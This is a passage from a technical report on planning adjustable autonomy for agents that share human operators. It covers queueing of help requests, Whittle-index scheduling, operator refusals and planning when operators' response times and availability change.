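A fair test of RIAACT would give every planner the same task, rewards and response-time data. The planners should include a discrete MDP with several step lengths, an interruptible TMDP with enough phases to fit the data, and a simple rule that tries to resolve each disagreement until a fixed time limit. For the single disagreement in the table, a well-chosen limit already achieves the values in the last column, so the test would need harder problems to show whether a more complicated planner is worth using.

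The designer would fit each planner to one part of a log of real responses and test it on the rest. The main measure should be the utility that each policy achieves, with a margin of error. The designer should also compare memory use and planning time, including the time spent fitting phases, with all planners running on the same machine. The comparison should then be repeated with wrong estimates of response times and of how often objections are useful, because a planner that does best only when its inputs are exact would be a poor choice for a fire department.

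The last stage would use enough real operators to separate differences between planners from differences between people. The researchers would need to measure workload as well as the outcome, because a planner could save more buildings by constantly interrupting the operators. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* presents STAR-SKY, a testbed that could suit such an experiment. It lets researchers change how people and machines share tasks, and its purpose is to study factors such as workload, fatigue and trust. So far it has produced benchmark data from a pilot study.

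## Planning for several human operators

RIAACT plans one decision for one commander. In many organisations, though, ten agents might share two or three operators, and giving each agent its own copy of the planner is not enough. The copies take little computation, with 70 control states in total if each has seven, but each copy assumes the same response time no matter how many of the other nine agents are asking questions at that moment.

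A single planner for the whole group can allow for this, but it has to cover every combination of the agents' states. Ten agents with seven control states each have $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, joint states. If there are two operators, each may be free or busy with any of ten requests, which multiplies the total by up to 121, to about 34 billion. Dividing time into 200 slices raises the total to nearly 7 trillion. If each agent has three options, the planner also has to compare up to 59,049 combinations of actions in every state.

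When the agents are interchangeable, the planner only has to track how many of them are in each state. Ten agents can be spread over seven states in 8,008 ways, an easily manageable number. This shortcut does not work when the agents differ in their deadlines or in how well they decide alone.

### When requests queue

With several agents, the response time is also no longer a fixed input, because it includes the time a request waits in the queue. Suppose each of ten agents sends a request every 60 minutes on average, and an operator takes 5 minutes on average to answer. Requests then arrive at $\lambda=1/6$ per minute, and each operator answers at $\mu=1/5$ per minute.

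The standard queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random, at the same average rate however many are already waiting. Answer times are exponential, operators take one request at a time in order of arrival, and agents never withdraw a request. With one operator, the mean response time is

$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}=\frac{1}{1/5-1/6}=30\text{ minutes}$$

The operator is busy 83% of the time, and a request takes 30 minutes on average, 25 of them in the queue. With two operators sharing one queue, the average total time falls to about 6 minutes.

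In the running example, the operator's answer is worth 6 more than the agent's decision, and the wait cost at first rises by 0.3 per minute. If the mean response time is 30 minutes, waiting gains only $6/30=0.2$ per minute, so the agent should not ask. Asking becomes worthwhile when the mean is below 20 minutes. With two operators, the agent should ask and take control back after about 4 minutes, for an expected utility of 5.19, compared with 5.86 from an operator who was always free.

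Ten real agents produce shorter queues than this model predicts, because an agent waiting for an answer does not ask another question. The last column of the table accounts for this by counting the 60 minutes to an agent's next question from the time it receives an answer.

| Operators | Mean response at a constant request rate (minutes) | Mean response with ten agents (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 11.6 |
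| 2 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

At 11.6 minutes, asking is barely worthwhile. The agent should take control back after 1.3 minutes and gains only 0.09 over deciding alone. The finite number of agents therefore matters a lot for a busy operator and very little when spare operators are available.

#### The response time depends on the policy

If all ten agents follow the advice not to ask, the operator has nothing to do and the response time falls to 5 minutes, so every agent should ask again. A designer who plans with measured response times may therefore find that the measurements no longer apply after deployment.

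One remedy is to show the agents whether an operator is free. In the running example, an agent that finds the only operator busy should usually decide alone instead of joining the queue. Suppose agents ask only when an operator is free and take control back after 4.62 minutes, at which point the operator drops the question. The probability that all $k$ operators are busy is then

$$P_k=\frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}a^i/i!}$$

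where $a$ is the request rate times the average time an operator spends on a request, here about 0.50. With one operator, 33% of decisions find the operator busy, and the average utility is 5.24. With two, the figures are 8% and 5.71. One operator whose status the agents can see is therefore slightly better here than two operators behind a queue that the agents cannot see and in which other requests are never withdrawn.

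Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, applied the same formula to remote operators who watch self-driving vehicles merge onto a motorway. A vehicle that finds no free operator merges unsupervised. They reconstructed a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties and found that remote supervision needed over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every vehicle. Sharing one pool of operators across a larger region reduced the number needed further.

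Pooling operators shortens response times in the ten-agent example. Two separate groups, each with ten agents and one operator, have a mean response time of 30 minutes at a constant request rate. If the groups share both operators, the mean falls to 16.4 minutes, below the 20-minute limit, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a queue.

#### What recent studies of operator time found

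*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long one person spent helping a single robot learn four tasks, and calculated the load from ten such robots. The operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages do not limit how many robots request help at once or how long they wait. If requests arrive at random and answer times are exponentially distributed, the mean time from request to completed answer is 1.4 times the mean answer time at a load of 30.8%, and six times at a load of 83%.

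Variation in answer times lengthens the queue too. *Queue & AI* (2026) models AI assistance that reduces the average human time per task but occasionally causes failures that take a long time to correct, so the average wait can rise. In the one-operator example, if assistance cuts the mean answer time from 5 to 4 minutes but raises its standard deviation from 5 to 10, the average time in the queue rises from 25 to 29 minutes. The paper also points out that careful review takes time away from other waiting tasks, so when people are scarce it can be sensible to review each draft less thoroughly.

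*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) includes in its simulation the staff time needed to load, receive, recover and clean the robots. This time rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to between 96 and 100 with four, on the paper's normalised daily scale. With staff time included, every robot fleet delivered late more often than human porters working without robots, mainly because requests queued for staff. A planner that counts only the minutes the robots save would miss these delays.

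All these calculations assume that an operator handles one request at a time, which may be too strict for some tasks. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people guiding automated vehicles past road works, found that participants could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one.

### Asking more than one person

In the strategies of Scerri and colleagues, the agent asks people one after another. The best order depends on the quality and speed of each person's answers, and on the value $u$ that the agent can expect if nobody answers soon. Asking person $i$ gains $r_i(Q_i-u)$ per minute, where $r_i$ is the rate at which the person answers and $Q_i$ is the value of the answer.

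Suppose a senior operator's answer is worth 10 and takes 5 minutes on average, while a deputy's is worth 8 and takes 2. The agent's own decision is worth 4, there is a hard deadline in 10 minutes, and waiting carries no other penalty. It is better to ask the senior operator while $u$ is above 6.67 and the deputy once it falls below that. The agent should ask the senior operator until 2.2 minutes before the deadline, then switch to the deputy, and decide for itself at the last moment if neither has answered. This strategy has an expected value of 9.30, compared with 9.19 for asking only the senior operator.

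#### Parallel requests

An agent could also ask two people at once and use the first answer. With two operators like the one in the running example, the best take-back time rises to 6.9 minutes and the expected utility rises from 5.86 to 8.13.

Much of this gain comes from the exponential distribution. The faster of two such operators takes 2.5 minutes on average, so if the other stops as soon as an answer arrives, together they spend an average of 5 minutes, the same as one operator alone. If both always needed exactly 5 minutes, a second request would double the work and bring the answer no sooner. Before using parallel requests, a designer should check that response times vary from person to person and that the agent can withdraw the second request in time.

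Letting an agent withdraw questions can increase the number that operators answer. Wang and colleagues show that an agent may ask sooner if it can keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question on finding it. In one example, this option raised the probability that the person had to answer from 0.50 to 0.75, yet lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a system uses its operators.

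#### Unequal skill and disagreement

When operators differ in skill, the agent may have to choose between a good answer later and a worse one now. Suppose the operator in the running example is busy, but a novice is free who answers just as quickly, with answers worth only 7. Asking the novice and taking control back after 2.3 minutes is worth 4.33, more than the 4 from deciding alone. Joining the queue for the better operator is worth less than either of these options.

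These calculations need a separate estimate of each person's skill. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes one way to collect the data. Every participant supervised the same recorded run of a simulated robot exploring a tunnel until they intervened, so the researchers could compare how soon people with different levels of expertise stepped in after a failure and how much their instructions helped the robot.

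Operators who answer the same question may disagree, and a majority vote is a poor way to settle the disagreement when their skills are very unequal. Suppose one operator is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the agent would do better to follow the best operator alone.

A second opinion is useful only if it can change the decision. Suppose the best operator is right 95% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure, and is unsure about one question in seven. If another operator answers those questions instead and is right 70% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.4%. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) studies when two people make better joint decisions while controlling robots in a simulation. According to the paper, search-and-rescue teams commonly have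 at least two operators for each robot, so planners for such teams cannot assume a single human answer. RIAACT would need to add states to its current seven for disagreements between operators, with their own resolution times.

### Shared plans and separate planners

RIAACT avoids a joint MDP by using a shared team plan. Schurr and colleagues call this a hybrid approach because it combines a TMDP for each team decision with ordinary teamwork rules. If each of six fire engines had its own seven control states, there would be $7^6=117,649$ joint control states, but one team decision needs only seven in total.

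Ten decisions made this way need only ten small models, but the models do not represent the commander's other work. If two decisions arise together, both plans use a response time of about three seconds for the commander, although one decision has to wait. A team plan can therefore coordinate several agents on a single decision, but it does not account for an operator who has several decisions to make.

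In a decentralised model, each agent acts on its own observations, without knowing everything the others have seen. This suits teams with unreliable communication, but the planner has to choose all the agents' policies together. The earlier four-step POMDP example had about 14 million possible plans for one agent, so two such agents have about $2\times10^{14}$ pairs of plans.

Agents that can communicate may not need a fully decentralised model. Wang and colleagues cite a method by Costen and colleagues (2024) that allocates an operator's help through bids, so a central program only has to compare them.

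### Ranking the waiting requests

The simplest alternative to a joint plan is a rule for choosing the next request. First come, first served is easy to implement, but it ignores how harmful each delay is. Suppose requests 1 and 2 are waiting, with penalties of $w_1$ and $w_2$ per minute of delay, and take $s_1$ and $s_2$ minutes to answer. Answering request 1 first delays request 2 by $s_1$ minutes, for a penalty of $w_2s_1$. The opposite order delays request 1 by $s_2$ minutes, for a penalty of $w_1s_2$. The operator should therefore start with the request that has the higher ratio $w/s$.

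For example, a question with a delay cost of 4 per minute that takes 10 minutes to answer has a ratio of 0.4, and one with a delay cost of 1 per minute that takes 2 minutes has a ratio of 0.5. Answering the shorter question first gives a total delay cost of 50, compared with 52 for the other order. This rule applies when every question needs an answer from the operator and the delay cost per minute is constant. Agents that can decide alone or solve the problem themselves need a different score.

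#### The Whittle index

Suppose agents had to pay a fee for each minute of operator time. The Whittle index of a request is the fee at which the agent would be indifferent between using the operator and doing without. Operators then help the requests with the highest indices. In the running example, the index after $t$ minutes is

$$0.2\times6-0.3e^{0.3t}$$

The index of the first agent's request starts at 0.90, falls to 0.65 after two minutes and reaches zero at the take-back time of 4.62 minutes. If a second agent would gain only 3 from an answer, but its wait cost rises at a constant 0.1 per minute, its index stays at $0.2\times3-0.1=0.5$. The operator should work on the first request for up to 2.8 minutes and then turn to the second, leaving the first agent to decide alone.

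The fee comes from simplifying the original problem. As *General Formulation and PCL-Analysis for Restless Bandits with Limited Observability* (2023) explains, Whittle replaced the limit on how many requests can receive help at each moment with a limit on the average over time. With a suitable fee, each request then becomes a separate small problem. Researchers call the original problem a restless bandit because requests keep changing even when nobody works on them. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) reviews similar policies for sending repair crews to failing machines and choosing which patients to treat after a disaster.

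#### Operators assisting many robots

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) applies the Whittle index to delivery robots. Each robot follows waypoints through a city, and at any waypoint it may enter a fault state that it cannot leave without help. An operator can rescue a stuck robot or drive one that is still working. With seven waypoints, a robot has 15 states, so ten robots have about 577 billion joint states. The index method needs only a table of 15 values for each robot.

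The index is meaningful only if the problem is "indexable", meaning that raising the fee never makes help worthwhile in a state where it was not worthwhile at a lower fee. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions that a designer can check for each robot separately. The conditions always hold if an operator can drive the robot to its next waypoint equally well whether or not it is stuck. If the operator can only reset a stuck robot, the conditions hold when faults are not too frequent and resets succeed often enough. In one example, the required chance of a successful reset was 14.6% per step.

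These conditions are stricter than necessary. When Dahiya and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with a discount factor of 0.99, 940 were indexable but only 452 met the conditions.

In tests with up to four robots and two operators, the policy's cost stayed within about 13% of the optimum, and the gap was larger with more robots per operator. In simulations with up to 25 robots, the policy did better than one-step and two-step lookahead rules, and much better than sending operators to stuck robots at random. Choosing which robots to help with this policy took microseconds on a desktop computer of the time, while two-step lookahead took about a minute for nine robots and three operators.

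The model assumes that all operators are identical, that the planner knows every robot's state and probabilities, and that the robots affect each other only by competing for help. It also lets operators switch robots at every step without losing time. A real operator who returns to a robot after several minutes has to work out what has changed, so frequent switching could cancel part of the gain.

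The robots have no deadline either. Adding one would make time part of each robot's state, but each robot would still have its own table. With seven control states and 200 time slices, ten robots would need ten tables of 1,400 values each instead of a single joint table.

#### Why separate scores can fail

Scoring each request on its own cannot always give the best order for answering them. Wang and colleagues prove this with three agents that can either search for missing information or ask a shared person, who answers one question per period. Delay costs 4 per period for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A search would find the answer with probability 0.75 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C. The table gives the expected total cost for each question the person could answer first.

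| Waiting tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | not waiting |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. When C is also waiting, the person should start with B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer C in the next period. If each question is scored separately, adding C cannot reverse the order of A and B.

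Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair of tasks. They solve every pair exactly, once with a shared person and once with a separate person for each task, and the penalty is the difference in cost. For two tasks that only the person can resolve, with no other work left, the penalty equals the lower of the two tasks' delay costs times the average wait until the person is next available. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, far fewer than the number of joint states.

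In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. A simpler policy that ignored competition for the person was 1.24% above the optimum on average and up to 21% above it. The pairwise policy's saving over the simpler one grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Wrong estimates reduced this benefit, and when the planner underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, the simpler policy did better on average.

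Another experiment tested the policy on language-model agents that chose suppliers, with a script playing the person. When searching was expensive and the person was available in a quarter of periods, the pairwise policy saved 11.2% on average compared with ignoring the competition. The saving varied widely across the ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%. When searching was expensive and the person was always available, the pairwise policy behaved identically to the one that ignored the competition. Coordinating questions therefore matters most when people are rarely available, and a designer should estimate their availability before adding coordination.

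### When people refuse an assignment

An operator may refuse a request or an assignment because it seems too risky or because someone else is better placed to do it. If a planner only replans after each refusal, the new plan may be just as unacceptable. In *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues include the chance of refusal in the plan from the start.

In an example with invented numbers, the best plan is worth 10, but people accept it only half the time. A second plan is worth 8, and people accept it 95% of the time. A refusal subtracts 1 and leaves time only for a plan worth 5. Proposing the second plan is then worth 7.8 on average, compared with 7.0 for proposing the best plan.

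The planner needs the probability that each group of people will refuse, and a count of how often each person has refused so far. For eight people with up to three refusals each, Wu and colleagues say these counts multiply the number of states by $3^8=6,561$. The factor is $4^8=65,536$ if zero refusals is counted as a separate possibility. Their solver first plans as if everyone will accept, using a tree search that samples possible futures. It then adds the refusals and recalculates the value of each proposal. This order keeps it from using most of its computation on long sequences of refusals.

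In a simulation, eight emergency responders had 17 tasks to complete before a radioactive cloud reached them. The maximum score was 170 points. With 200 samples per decision, the two-pass method scored at least 28 points more than replanning after each refusal. An ordinary tree search on the same model needed 10,000 samples to reach a similar score.

Wu and colleagues then ran two 30-minute field exercises, each with a different group of eight people. The group whose planner replanned after refusals rejected eight plans and completed 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes. The other group rejected none and completed 80% in 17 minutes. With only one run per method, the difference could easily be due to the people involved, and the researchers do not claim it is conclusive.

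Their model also assumes that nothing else changes while people consider a plan. For an urgent handover, the planner would need to include the time each refusal takes. A quick refusal can still be useful because the agent can immediately ask someone else, but if the person doesn't answer, the agent has to wait until the take-back time.

### Guarantees and tests with people

| Approach | Guarantee | Tests |
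|---|---|---|
| Asking ranked people in turn (Scerri and colleagues) | best strategy if the inputs are exact | simulated groups |
| Shared team plan (Schurr and colleagues) | none for several decisions at once | simulated human |
| Queueing formula (Hickert and colleagues) | exact under its assumptions | reconstructed traffic |
| Whittle index (Dahiya and colleagues) | none for a fixed number of operators | simulation |
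| Pairwise policy (Wang and colleagues) | at most twice the optimal cost when no search can succeed | simulation, and language-model agents with a scripted person |
| Planning for refusals (Wu and colleagues) | none proved | simulation, and one field exercise with eight people |

None of these approaches both offers a guarantee and has had its multi-person planning tested with real operators. Friday worked with real people for months, but it usually asked only its own user. The guarantees also depend on inputs that are hard to estimate for human operators, such as how often they are available.

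Larger studies with several operators have tested other parts of the system. For example, *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) studied how an interface affected operators' awareness, trust and share of the work, using 28 people and eight real robots. It did not test a planner that decides whom to ask or how long to wait.

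## When response times change

A correct estimate of response time can be badly wrong a week later because operators take on other work, leave their desks, or learn to answer familiar questions faster. Meanwhile, the agent keeps following the policy it computed from the old estimate.

The response times of Friday's users changed several times a day. Scerri and colleagues allowed five minutes for a response at a workstation, an hour by handheld device, and about two days for a user to decide whether to present at a research meeting. Friday had to change its strategy when its user moved. The researchers add that where response rates and wait costs vary little between decisions, a single strategy may always be enough, and even the decision trees that failed in Electric Elves might learn it from a small amount of data.

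### The cost of a stale rate

In the running example, the mean response time is 5 minutes and the agent should take control back after 4.62 minutes. Suppose the true mean rises to 20 minutes and nobody tells the planner. Waiting now gains only $0.05\times6=0.3$ per minute. The wait cost starts rising at that same rate and then speeds up, so the agent should decide at once, for a value of 4. If it still waits up to 4.62 minutes, it gets

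$$4+6\,(1-e^{-0.05\times4.62})-1.2\,(e^{0.25\times4.62}-1)=2.63$$

The loss is 1.37 per decision, over a hundred times the 0.01 that five-minute time steps cost in the same example.

| True mean response (minutes) | Best wait (minutes) | Best expected utility | Utility of waiting 4.62 minutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.68 | 8.69 | 8.50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 4.62 | 5.86 | 5.86 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 4.36 | 3.94 | 0.42 |
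| 20 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.63 | 1.37 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 2.42 |

An operator who speeds up does little harm here, because the agent still asks and usually gets its answer. But if the planner believes the mean response time is 20 minutes when the operator has returned to 5, the agent never asks. It then loses 1.86 on every decision and collects no response times that would show that the operator has sped up.

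### Adding what the agent can see

The simplest remedy is to include whatever predicts the response time in the state, if the agent can observe it. Friday could observe its user's location and which device would carry the message. In the earlier planner with seven control states and 200 time slices, recording which of three locations the user is in would raise the number of states from 1,400 to 4,200. Each location needs its own response-time distribution, so the designer also has to split the log of past requests by location.

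Some organisations make this adjustment by hand. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, where customer-service agents follow escalation rules whose thresholds can change when staff are short. Their model does not include such changes, and they leave unknown parameters to future research.

The framework that Shekhar and colleagues outlined in a conference abstract also lets the agent consider how a request now will affect the operator's attention later. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) have since published a short proof, in *From Proposal to Execution*, that the resulting model is still an ordinary MDP. They combine each task state with each possible context, which consists of the level of autonomy and the operator's attention. For example, four levels of autonomy and three of attention give the planner twelve times as many states.

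A separate function determines how the agent's proposal and the operator's role combine in each context. If the agent suggests crossing a bridge, an attentive operator accepts or rejects it, while an inattentive one may ignore it and trigger a fallback. The designer describes each kind of outcome once and reuses that description wherever it applies. The next state then depends only on the current state and the joint action, and the proof requires no other property.

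The proof assumes that the agent can observe the operator's attention. If it cannot, the problem is a POMDP. The later paper also claims less than the abstract, which claimed behaviour beyond the scope of existing models. It says that an ordinary transition model could express the same thing, and presents the framework as a clearer way to write it. The framework makes it easier for a designer to describe operators whose speed changes, but the designer still has to obtain their response rates.

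### Letting the rate switch during a wait

A planner that includes the operator's context in its state also needs to account for changes in that context before the operator answers. An operator who is away may soon return. The designer can model these changes by giving each mode, such as away or present, its own response rate and adding rates of switching between modes.

Suppose an operator who is away answers at a rate of 1/60 per minute. If this rate never changed, the agent should decide immediately and get 4. But if the operator returns after two minutes on average, then stays and answers at the usual rate of 0.2 per minute, the agent should ask. It should wait up to 1.9 minutes for the operator to return and, if the operator does, keep waiting until 4.62 minutes after the request. This plan is worth about 4.52.

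With two visible modes, the model has 2,800 states instead of 1,400. The designer must also estimate the switching rates, which requires a record of when operators came and went.

### Inferring the mode from silence

Often the agent cannot see which mode the operator is in. Suppose the operator is at the desk with probability 0.8, with a mean response time of 5 minutes, and otherwise away, with a mean of 60. After $t$ minutes without an answer, Bayes' rule gives

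$$P(\text{away}\mid\text{silent for }t)=\frac{0.2\,e^{-t/60}}{0.2\,e^{-t/60}+0.8\,e^{-t/5}}$$

After ten minutes of silence, the two terms are 0.169 and 0.108, so the probability of being away has risen from 0.2 to 0.61. As with the lost calls earlier, the chance of an answer in the next minute falls as the silence continues.

| What the planner assumes | Longest wait (minutes) | Expected utility |
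|---|---|---|
| One mode with the overall mean of 16 minutes | 0.74 | 4.44 |
| One mode with a mean of 5 minutes | 4.62 | 5.00 |
| Two modes that the agent cannot see | 3.46 | 5.12 |
| Two modes that the agent can see | 4.62 at the desk, 0 if away | 5.49 |

Averaging the two modes into one rate is the worst choice. The mean of 16 minutes matches neither mode, and it makes the agent give up on an operator who is usually about to answer. Inferring the mode from silence gains 0.12 over ignoring the away mode, and observing the mode directly gains another 0.37, because the agent has already incurred much of the penalty for waiting by the time silence is informative. A calendar entry or screen-lock signal that shows whether the operator is at the desk could help more than a better solver.

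Inference becomes more useful when decisions follow each other closely, because the agent can carry its belief from one to the next. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only while the probability that the operator is away is below 0.82. If the operator has not moved in the meantime, the agent reaches that point after waiting a total of 15.8 minutes on unanswered requests, and should then stop asking for a while.

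How long it should stop for depends on how soon operators return. Let $q$ be the probability that the operator is away, $u$ the rate of leaving the desk and $v$ the rate of returning. While a request is outstanding and unanswered,

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=u(1-q)-vq+(r_{\text{desk}}-r_{\text{away}})\,q(1-q)$$

The first two terms describe the operator's movements. The third is the evidence from the operator's silence, which the model of Alt and colleagues omits. If operators leave after two hours and return after half an hour on average, $q$ reaches 0.54 after ten minutes without a response, instead of 0.61, and never exceeds 0.83. Once the agent withdraws its request, the third term disappears and $q$ moves back towards 0.2, with the difference halving in about 17 minutes.

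As in the earlier example of the attentive or absent operator, a grid of 21 beliefs turns 1,400 states into 29,400 entries. The number of entries grows rapidly with more hidden modes, as it does in POMDPs.

### Learning the rate while working

All the remedies so far need a rate for each mode. If the rates themselves drift, the agent can keep estimating them from its own requests, but deciding how much old data to keep is difficult.

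Suppose the log contains 100 answers in 500 minutes of waiting when the mean response time rises from 5 to 20 minutes. The next ten requests, each with a limit of 4.62 minutes, will produce roughly two answers in 41 minutes of waiting. Added to the full log, they raise the estimated mean only to 5.3 minutes. On their own they give the correct 20 minutes, but an estimate based on two answers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A common compromise is to give each observation less weight as it ages. The designer can choose how fast the weights fall by replaying old logs and comparing the utility each rate would have achieved.

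In the simplest version, the agent re-solves its MDP between requests using the new estimate of response times, so nothing has to be added to the state. However, the agent doesn't account for the possibility that asking now will improve later estimates. To plan for that, it needs the estimate as part of the state. Allowing 20 possible estimates would increase the number of states from 1,400 to 28,000.

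### Planning for a range of rates

When there is too little data to track the changes, the designer can choose one policy that does tolerably well across a range of response times. If the mean response time may be anywhere from 5 to 20 minutes, deciding at once has the best worst case. It guarantees 4, but loses 1.86 compared with the best policy if the operator is fast. Most designers would do better to choose a policy of waiting up to 2.5 minutes, which loses at most about 0.35 compared with the best policy for any true rate in the range.

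A worst-case planner needs no extra states, but it must find the most harmful rate at each step of the backward sweep. If the rate can change at every step, the plan guards against an operator who slows down whenever that does the most harm, which makes the plan too cautious. Minimising the largest loss is harder step by step, so the designer can instead compare a few candidate policies across the range of rates. If response times are exponential, the solver of van de Glind and colleagues can already check whether one policy meets a target for every rate in an interval.

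### Why a continuous clock doesn't help

A continuous clock makes the take-back time more precise, but that precision doesn't help if the response rate is wrong. Every solver described earlier takes the response-time distribution as an input, and this distribution affects all the value functions the solver computes. In CPH, a slower response changes the probability of a self-transition, so value iteration has to start again. A response faster than the common rate also requires repeating uniformisation.

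In Boyan and Littman's TMDP, outcomes and durations may depend on the time of day, so a designer could include a slow hour at lunchtime. The model cannot represent an operator who slows down at unpredictable moments unless the designer adds the operator's mode, such as normal or slow, to the discrete state. Each mode then needs its own value function, and if each mode takes nine phases to describe, two modes need 18.

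A fixed-step MDP also has to be solved again, but for a model with 1,400 states this only requires recalculating the slice probabilities and running one backward sweep. The designer can also solve any of these models in advance for several rates, store the policies, and let the agent choose among them as its estimate of the rate changes. Each stored policy still assumes that the current rate will last until the deadline.

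### When the answers change instead

The take-back rule compares the growth of the wait cost with the response rate times the quality gap, so a drop in quality can have the same effect as a slowdown. If the operator still takes five minutes on average but the value of the answers drops from 10 to 5.5, the agent should decide at once, as it should when the mean rises to 20 minutes. The response-time log would look normal, and it may even seem to improve if a tired operator approves everything without reading it. Most research on changing operators concerns their answers rather than their speed.

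#### Learning what a person will approve

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. There are four levels. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the second, the agent must get approval before acting. At the third, it acts under supervision, and the person can override it. At the fourth, it acts alone. The system learns from approvals, refusals and overrides how likely each response is in each situation, and finds the level with the lowest penalty. It must ask permission before trying a level it is not yet allowed to use.

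The state includes the current autonomy level, and each action must also specify a level, so four levels make up to four times as many states and four times as many actions. Basich and colleagues prove that the system eventually finds the best level for every situation if it keeps visiting all of them and the person's responses follow a fixed distribution. They acknowledge that people may change their responses as they watch the system work, but expect the responses to settle if the system's abilities stay the same.

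They tested the system in simulation, with a delivery robot on a campus and a car passing an obstacle. On a single repeated delivery, the robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode and none by the hundredth. After 150 episodes and about 275 responses, it had reached the best level in nearly all the states its policy could visit. With random deliveries, this took about 450 episodes and 375 responses. The model omits response delays, so the system learns whether a person will approve but not how long approval will take.

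A person may also seem inconsistent because the agent's model is missing a variable. If a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and cannot tell the two kinds apart, a person who correctly approves only the first kind will seem to answer at random. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by adding detail to the state when the existing state cannot explain the feedback, and describes preliminary tests on a prototype vehicle. Response times could also vary because of something the model leaves out, such as the device or the time of day, so a designer should check for this before concluding that operators have become erratic.

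#### Several operators in visible states

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the 2020 model to several operators whose condition changes. Each operator may be available, partly available or busy, with a good or poor connection. The planner observes these conditions and has a model of how they tend to change, so it can plan to need help when the right person is likely to be free.

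In one simulation, a drone photographed four sites, and an operator shared by several drones could take pictures or check them. The drone's location and the status of the pictures give 324 task states. The operator can be in three states, which raises the total to 972 before counting levels of autonomy. Ten such operators would multiply the number of task states by $3^{10}=59,049$ instead of three.

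The extended model scored 188 and the 2020 model scored 116 when both had complete knowledge of the system's true competence. All of the gain came from asking for less human help, which cut the cost of help from 144 to 24. The reward for the task itself fell from 260 to 213, so the ranking depends on how heavily the designer weights the operator's time. Another planner that also had access to the operator's state and included the cost of help scored 175, which suggests that most of the advantage came from having that information. When the systems had to learn, the extended model found the best level of autonomy in every state, and the 2020 model found it in 78% of them.

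In a second simulation, with delivery vehicles and two remote operators, the extended model had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, 1% to 19% below that of the 2020 model. The 2020 model also produced about twice as many requests for help. Both simulations used software operators whose availability changed according to probabilities written into the planner. Mahmud and colleagues list hidden operator states and online learning of the operator model as future work.

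#### Hidden fatigue and skill

Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, had already studied operators whose state is hidden. Their planner infers that state from the results of the operator's work, without sensors on the operator. In their version of the drone problem, an alert person takes a good photograph with probability 0.9, a tired one with probability 0.3, and the drone alone with probability 0.6. The person is the better choice for the next picture if the probability that they are alert is above 0.5. If the planner estimates this probability at 0.8 and the person then takes a bad photograph, the estimate falls to 0.36 by Bayes' rule, and the drone should take over.

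They also gave the planner a wrong fatigue rate, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a stale model. The planner assumed an even chance that the person would be tired after seven tasks, but the simulated person tired sooner or later than that. When the person tired sooner, a planner that assumed fatigue after seven tasks used much more petrol, because it kept handing control to someone who was already failing. The planner that updated a belief about fatigue from the person's results stopped handing over control after the failures, which made up for much of the error in the model.

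The second test used the computer game Angry Birds, with one program simulating a skilled human player and another an unskilled one. The planner was not told which player it had in each game. It did better when it kept a belief about the player's skill than when it treated the two players as a single average player, except when nearly all the players were of the same kind. Starting with a wrong estimate of the proportion of skilled players made no significant difference.

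Costen and colleagues model a drone operator who never recovers from fatigue, so their planner loses nothing by never asking the operator again. Real operators take breaks, so a planner for them needs to include a rate of recovery and occasionally test whether the operator has recovered.

#### Evidence from real people

Milliken (2017), in *Modeling Human Expertise for Providing Adaptive Levels of Robot Shared Autonomy*, tested a POMDP with people. The model estimates a driver's skill from their steering and gives less skilled drivers more help. In the first of two user studies, 14 people drove a simulated robot around obstacles, and strong assistance reduced collisions more for drivers the model classified as beginners. In the second, beginners rated the assistance more favourably than experts did. Milliken also ran the model on an underwater vehicle off the coast of Oregon. *Learning When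 a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also treats the remote operator's expertise as hidden, and its method learns from past interactions when a request for help is likely to be useful.

Neither system estimates response times. Electric Elves is this report's main example of a planner that worked with real people and used different response times for different situations, and its developers supplied those times.

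### Signs that the model is out of date

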